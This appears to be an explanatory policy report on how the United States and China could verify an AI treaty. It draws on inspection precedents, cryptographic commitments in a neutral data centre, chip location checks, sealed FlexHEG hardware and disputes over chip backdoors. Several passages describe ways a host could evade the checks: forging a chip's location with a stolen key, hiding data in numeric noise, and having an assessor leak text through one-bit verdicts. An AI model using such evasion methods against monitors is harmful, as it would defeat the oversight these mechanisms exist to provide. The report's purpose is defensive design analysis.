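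The first round of 2026 began on 27 May. A nine-member team from the four former Soviet states, led by a Russian lieutenant colonel, entered China at Tongjiang, according to the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily. (The 1997 rules seem to limit teams to seven, so the countries may have changed them since, or the newspaper may have counted support staff.) The team spent three days with a patrol-boat unit of a Chinese border brigade. Chinese officers described the unit's layout and staffing, and the visitors then toured its equipment stores and barracks and signed a report. Nine Chinese inspectors then crossed into Russia to check an air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan. Another Chinese team inspected a rocket artillery unit in Primorye in late August, the Russian news agency Interfax reported.

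This is good evidence that China will let officers who work for a former enemy's government into its military bases. It weakens the idea that Beijing objects in principle to inspectors of a particular nationality. It is poor evidence of how well such inspections catch cheating, because the countries must keep the data confidential and most public reports come from their own armed forces, which announce that everyone has complied.

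China also had little reason to cheat. By June 2025 troop levels were below the agreed limits, according to a Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan statement carried in CentralasianLIGHT.org's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025). Relations have changed too. Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* reports that President Vladimir Putin called China and Russia "natural allies" in the week of a Chinese inspection. By contrast, the limits in an AI agreement would probably restrain companies that badly wanted to exceed them, and the inspectors would come from China's main rival.

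### An American and Chinese team

The simplest design to borrow is ABACC's. The United States and China could create one agency with equal numbers of staff from each country and a single set of accounting rules. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's AI clusters. Training them together would help, because inspectors who measured computing power differently would disagree about whether a cluster was within the limit.

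A joint team would include inspectors from both countries in each visit. ABACC and the border inspections don't require this, and the host's nationals take part in them mainly as escorts or plant staff. At a cluster in Texas, three Chinese and three American inspectors might count the chips together. The Americans could object if a Chinese colleague asked about something outside the agreement, and the Chinese could check that the Americans were not ignoring a locked room. Each half would need the right to report to its own government, or a three-to-three split could deadlock the team, as happened in the Korean commission.

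Neither using a mixed team nor calling a rival's nationals advisers would keep training code secret. The Resende method would better protect some secrets. An agency could compare the computing power a cluster could have supplied with the amount its declared jobs used. For example, 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 6.5 million, the inspectors would have to ask about the other 700,000. The chips may have been idle during those hours, but at 40 per cent of their top speed they could have performed about 10²⁴ operations, enough for the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow.

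The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Inspectors may be able to find missing uranium because it still exists somewhere, but an hour of computing leaves no material to weigh, so they would depend on the meters and logs being accurate. They also can't use this method to determine whether a job of the permitted size used a forbidden training technique.

The border agreements also offer a useful way to schedule visits. In May and June 2026 the two inspections took place within days of each other, so each side was host and visitor in the same round. If American and Chinese inspections were paired the same way, a government that blocked one would immediately risk losing its own. The two governments could also copy the fixed yearly quota and the list of named inspectors. They should not copy the ten days' notice, because a company could use that time to delete its records, or the exempt districts,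 where it could hide a training run.

Both precedents took years to produce inspections. Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC nearly six years after their presidents' first joint nuclear declaration. China and its neighbours held a trial inspection more than nine years after the 1990 principles. At the faster of these speeds, the AI dialogue that began in September 2026 would produce an inspection agency in about 2032. The United States and China could start sooner and less formally by each inviting a few of the other's engineers to tour one commercial cluster, as Alfonsín did when he showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu.

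## Replacing inspectors with hardware and a neutral data centre

Inspectors can't forget training code once they have read it, so researchers have proposed having computers check the most sensitive records instead of foreign inspectors. In the most detailed version, by Harack and colleagues, the records go to a data centre on neutral ground, and only the result of the check leaves it. Other designs build the checks into the AI chips.

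### From Texas to a neutral data centre

The neutral data centre relies on cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a record without revealing it. A computer makes one with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. If m is the record, r is a long random number and H is the hash function, the commitment c is:

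c = H(r, m)

The host hands over c at the time of the work and keeps the record m and the random number r secret. If it later reveals both to a checking computer, the computer can recalculate c and confirm that the record has not changed since. The random number stops the inspecting state from testing guesses about the record's contents against c. With SHA-256, a common hash function, c is 64 characters long, however large the record is.

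Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas under an agreement with China that limits the size of training runs and bans certain methods. Before the run starts, both governments examine the hardware in Texas and in the neutral data centre, and set up cameras and sensors to detect later changes. They also give each site a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data can't cross unnoticed. The simplest way to do this is to have no outside connection. Otherwise, network equipment can record everything that crosses the boundary, or use keys from both governments to encrypt everything that leaves.

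During the run, the Texas cluster sends Beijing commitments to its code, training data and results. These are short strings of characters that reveal nothing about the contents. The AI chips can produce the commitments themselves through confidential computing, or separate network devices can produce them from the traffic between chips. Separate devices would also work with older chips, but chips exchange too much data to put a device on every connection. Harack and colleagues suggest placing the devices around "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together.

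The company then sends its encrypted records to the neutral data centre, where computers recalculate the commitments. If the company has replaced its real code with a more innocent version, the recalculated commitments won't match the originals. If they do match, the computers run the tests the two governments have agreed on, such as adding up the operations and searching the code for banned methods. Washington and Beijing both learn whether the run complied, and the centre deletes the records.

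Confidential computing lets both governments trust this process. A chip that supports confidential computing contains a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign a statement of what software is running. Each government can check the statement to confirm that only the approved program handled the files. The company can hide its code from Beijing, which can also keep its test questions from the company, since the company might otherwise train its model to pass them.

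Harack and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the Texas cluster locks the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The company can't use the model until the tests are over and Beijing releases its key. This would give the company a strong reason to clear up doubts quickly, but it would also let Beijing delay an American product by withholding its key. Few American companies would accept that without a firm deadline.

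The two governments would control the neutral data centre together, so that nothing entered or left unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. Choosing the centre's location would raise many of the same arguments about neutrality as choosing third-country inspectors, though the host country would not need to see any records. Having several centres in different countries would prevent any one government from using the threat of a shutdown to win concessions.

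Companies could even train their models in such centres. They would then never have to move the records, and a country that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there.

The design can check only rules that a program can test. It also works badly for AI systems that use the internet, since they can send and receive data that the records don't cover. A determined host might also smuggle information past the perimeter by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where it would look like noise.

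Security is a bigger worry. Harack and colleagues cite RAND research finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable attackers. A building that received both countries' best AI secrets would attract every major intelligence service. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start at once, but some of the building's security problems have no publicly known solution. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact mathematically without revealing the data behind it, might one day make the building unnecessary, but they currently take far too much computation to use on large models.

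### Assessors who may send out one bit

Automated tests will sometimes be inconclusive. A program might flag a piece of code as a banned method, while the company insists that it is a routine repair. Harack and colleagues propose then sending a human assessor into the neutral data centre. The assessor could report each judgement only as "complies" or "does not comply". The signal could be as simple as a flag that both governments can see from outside the building.

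A single one-bit judgement is too little to describe a training method, but a dishonest assessor who made 1,000 of them could in theory use them to spell out about 125 characters of text. An agreement would need to limit the number of judgements or have several assessors vote on each one.

The assessors' memories would still be a risk after they left, so the proposal includes a work ban or, at the extreme, years of isolation. To make this less wasteful, Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors see the most sensitive material early and spend the rest of their restricted years on less sensitive cases.

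An assessor's nationality would matter most at this stage. A Chinese assessor who returned to Beijing would be beyond the reach of American courts, so the Chinese government would have to enforce a work ban meant to keep American secrets from it. A Swiss assessor would be easier to hold to the ban, because Swiss courts could enforce it and neither the United States nor China would control them. The one-bit rule would therefore work better with assessors from third countries than with American or Chinese ones.

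### Chips that report their location

Some simpler proposals only need a chip to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs an answer with its private key, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres to the chip can be no more than:

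d = 300 × t ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 km of it. Signals in cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer. A host can delay an answer to make a chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look nearer.

This would be enough to show that a chip registered in Texas had not moved to Shanghai. It would not identify the building or show what the chip was doing. The low precision may make the method more acceptable to armed forces.

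The main weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. A smuggler could leave a small computer with the stolen key in Texas to answer location checks while the chip worked in China.

### Sealed chips

A more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would make the chip hard to tamper with and give it rules to follow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which encrypts and signs data leaving the enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secrets inside, including the private key. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out many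 microscopic fuses on it.

The guarantee processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare later with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip may communicate with. Limiting communication could be useful even without access to any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data.

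Retrofitting matters because data centres already contain millions of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, considers both new chips with the mechanism built in and equipment added to existing chips.

A host country might fear the chips' tamper protection more than the inspection. If sensors can disable a chip after tampering, a software error or a hostile signal might disable thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any device that can enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

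### What existed by late 2026

Confidential computing is the most mature part of these plans. Nvidia already sells it as a feature of the H100 and later chips. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 project by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, as a practical example of using confidential computing to test AI models.

But Nvidia did not design the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and under an AI agreement the host would keep the machines in its own building. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, which also let them defeat the checks that Nvidia's confidential computing depended on. A government that wanted to cheat could do the same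 unless cameras and inspectors kept its engineers away from the machines.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated working software that checks where its chips are, but had not released it. According to The Decoder, the software measures network delays and uses the chips' confidential computing features. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it could help a company show where its chips are but would not catch one that wanted to hide them.

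There is no known neutral data centre of this kind, and no known commercial cluster runs under FlexHEG protection. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, but no finished version has publicly appeared. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the basic parts as work to be done, including network devices, power sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small clusters that both sides trust. They expected that hosts could get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress on them.

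### Why people would still have to visit

Physical visits could begin much sooner. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could count chips and set up security cameras immediately, and that more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Two governments that wanted an agreement next year would therefore rely heavily on inspectors.

People would still be necessary once the technology was ready. A signed message shows which key signed it, but someone has to confirm that the key belongs to the chip in the rack and that no unregistered machine is hidden behind a wall. These checks get harder as electronics shrink, because smaller transmitters are easier to hide.

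Repairs would also need supervision. AI chips fail often, so one that stops responding may just be broken. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. If an inspector had to watch every replacement, a site of that size would need an inspector nearly three times a day. The agreement could instead require companies to leave broken chips in place until the next scheduled visit, which would somewhat reduce the site's computing power.

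Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If they check n chips at random and a share p of all the chips is missing or altered, the probability that they find at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1 per cent and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The same 300 checks would do about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000. A small team could probably finish them in a few days if each check involved reading a serial number and testing the chip's key.

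However, 1 per cent of a very large cluster is a lot of computing power. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it is 1,000 chips, which could in about a month complete the largest training run that the MIRI draft treaty would allow. The inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing 100 missing chips, or 0.1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that a check always recognises a bad chip. If checks recognise only half of bad chips, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. This is a minor concern for missing chips, because an empty slot is easy to see, but a serious one for chips with altered circuits. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known way to map them destroys the chip layer by layer. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can prove that two such chips are identical, so a clean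 result for one is little evidence that another is unaltered.

Sampling is also weak where a single bad part can do the harm. One altered chip inside a trusted group might be able to copy the group's secrets. If one of 100,000 chips is altered, checking 300 at random gives a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

Sampling at declared sites cannot find undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching the country for secret data centres. This would require access to chip factories, including Chinese ones, and a reliable account of chips already sold or smuggled. Even small undeclared sites could matter, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might be able to share one training run over long distances.

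Baker and colleagues would also use people to look for hidden sites. Three of their six verification methods are technical, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each government's own intelligence work.

### The H20 dispute

The technical methods all depend on someone's equipment, and China has already raised suspicions about an American chip. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature.

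Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should never have them. The Chinese regulator is not known to have published evidence for its accusation.

Beijing may have had other motives, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its suspicion would be difficult to disprove because finished chips are so hard to inspect, and news from the United States soon made it look more reasonable. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of this, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. The trackers show that American officials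 were willing to hide devices among goods they expected to reach China, although a tracker in a shipment is different from a backdoor in a chip.

American legislators want to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it requires differ. The House China committee described location verification as one of the bill's main provisions, in a release reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), however, the Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not force companies to build tracking or remote shut-off functions into their chips, and lets some existing security practices count towards compliance.

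The two accounts are compatible if the bill requires companies to know where their chips are but lets them choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as methods under the bill as drafted, so a chip-tracking law may still leave some of the work to human inspectors.

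The American chip industry disagrees about whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

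The scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has improved the bill's chances. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering new limits on chip sales two days later. The Chip Security Act is one of three such bills that could become part of the annual defence bill.

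If Congress passes a strict version, that could make location checks harder to use in an agreement with China. The agreement would rely on much the same technology, which Beijing would know as an American tool for keeping chips out of China. An agreement could try to change that view by sending the results to both governments and applying the same checks to American sites. It would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, which American law can't require to have location checks.

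Washington would have similar fears about Chinese equipment. It has spent years removing Huawei's products from American telecommunications networks, and Huawei also makes AI chips. An American AI company would be very unlikely to let a sealed Huawei device read the traffic between its chips.

Britain tried to address such fears by having a centre in Banbury review the source code of Huawei equipment for British networks, starting in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, whom British security officials had cleared. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because reviewers could not reliably confirm that the code they read was the code running in the networks. An AI agreement would face the same problem if inspectors approved a design but could not match it to the finished devices.

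### The British and Norwegian detector

Britain and Norway avoided part of this problem by designing a measuring device together. In 2007 they began a project on how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear-armed country had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container held a real weapon without learning how it worked. Both countries had legal as well as military reasons for this secrecy, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help others acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help.

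Their answer was an "information barrier". A detector measured the radiation from the container, and a simple computer compared it with agreed criteria. The inspectors saw only a green or red light, so the device revealed only one bit of information, as the assessors in the neutral data centre would.

The two countries tested the arrangement in Norway in June 2009, with their usual roles reversed. The Norwegians played hosts from an imaginary nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how hosts and inspectors manage access to a sensitive site. The two countries later developed a version of the detector for plutonium.

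The joint design dealt with two fears. The host worried that the device might record secret details of the weapon, and the inspectors worried that it might show a green light for an empty box. Engineers from both sides had the full design, so they could look for either fault. They kept the electronics simple because any extra part could be used to hide something.

A common safeguard is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart, so the host can't know in advance which device to rig. The device that measured the secret object normally stays with the host, because it might have stored information about the object.

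The project is more encouraging about method than about politics or scale. Britain and Norway are NATO allies, and Norway had no nuclear weapons of its own to hide. They still needed years to develop a device for answering a single question about radiation. A device that checks a training run would have to handle far more data and run far more complicated software, and each government would employ skilled people to find ways around it.

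### Who designs, builds and installs the equipment

An AI agreement could still copy the method for the simpler equipment, which is why Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the AI chip. A network monitor or power meter can use older, simpler electronics, which are much easier to examine under a microscope than an advanced AI chip. American and Chinese engineers could also watch a factory make them. Doing the same for leading AI chips would open the industry's most secret factories and designs to a rival.

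If the two sides could not agree on one device, each could supply its own. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of connecting separately designed monitors to the same traffic, with each issuing its own commitments. If the commitments differed, both governments would know that a device was faulty or rigged. A third country could supply another monitor to help identify which one. Only the host's monitor would keep a readable copy of the data. But the foreign monitor would still process secret traffic, so the host would have to shield it and control everything it sent out.

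Designing equipment together is much less risky for AI companies than inspecting code together. A Chinese engineer could study every circuit of a power meter in a Geneva laboratory without learning anything about an American company's models. Harack and colleagues also suggest publishing designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Experts from any country could then check the engineers' work, so the engineers' nationality would matter less.

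Manufacturing needs more care, since a factory could add something that is not in the published design. Random checks by both sides would help if the devices were simple enough to examine. They would help much less with the AI chips, so the United States would largely be trusting Huawei if it had to rely on the security features built into a Huawei chip, and China would largely be trusting Nvidia if it had to rely on those in an Nvidia chip.

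Installing the hardware would still bring the rival's nationals into the data centre. The host's technicians could connect, repair and replace the equipment, but the inspecting state would want someone to watch them. These visitors would look at cables, seals and serial numbers, with the screens off. Their task would be closer to counting chips than to reading code, so hosts could more easily accept them from a rival country. Technicians from third countries could also do much of this work, because it requires no experience of training frontier models.

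Hardware therefore shifts most of the nationality problem from the people who read secrets to the people who design, make and install the machines, but it doesn't remove the problem. The shift is an improvement for training code and weights, where human inspection is most dangerous. Hardware would be of little use for counting chips, which people can already do. Until engineers have built the equipment and attackers have failed to break it, neither government could safely rely on it to protect a company's most valuable secrets.
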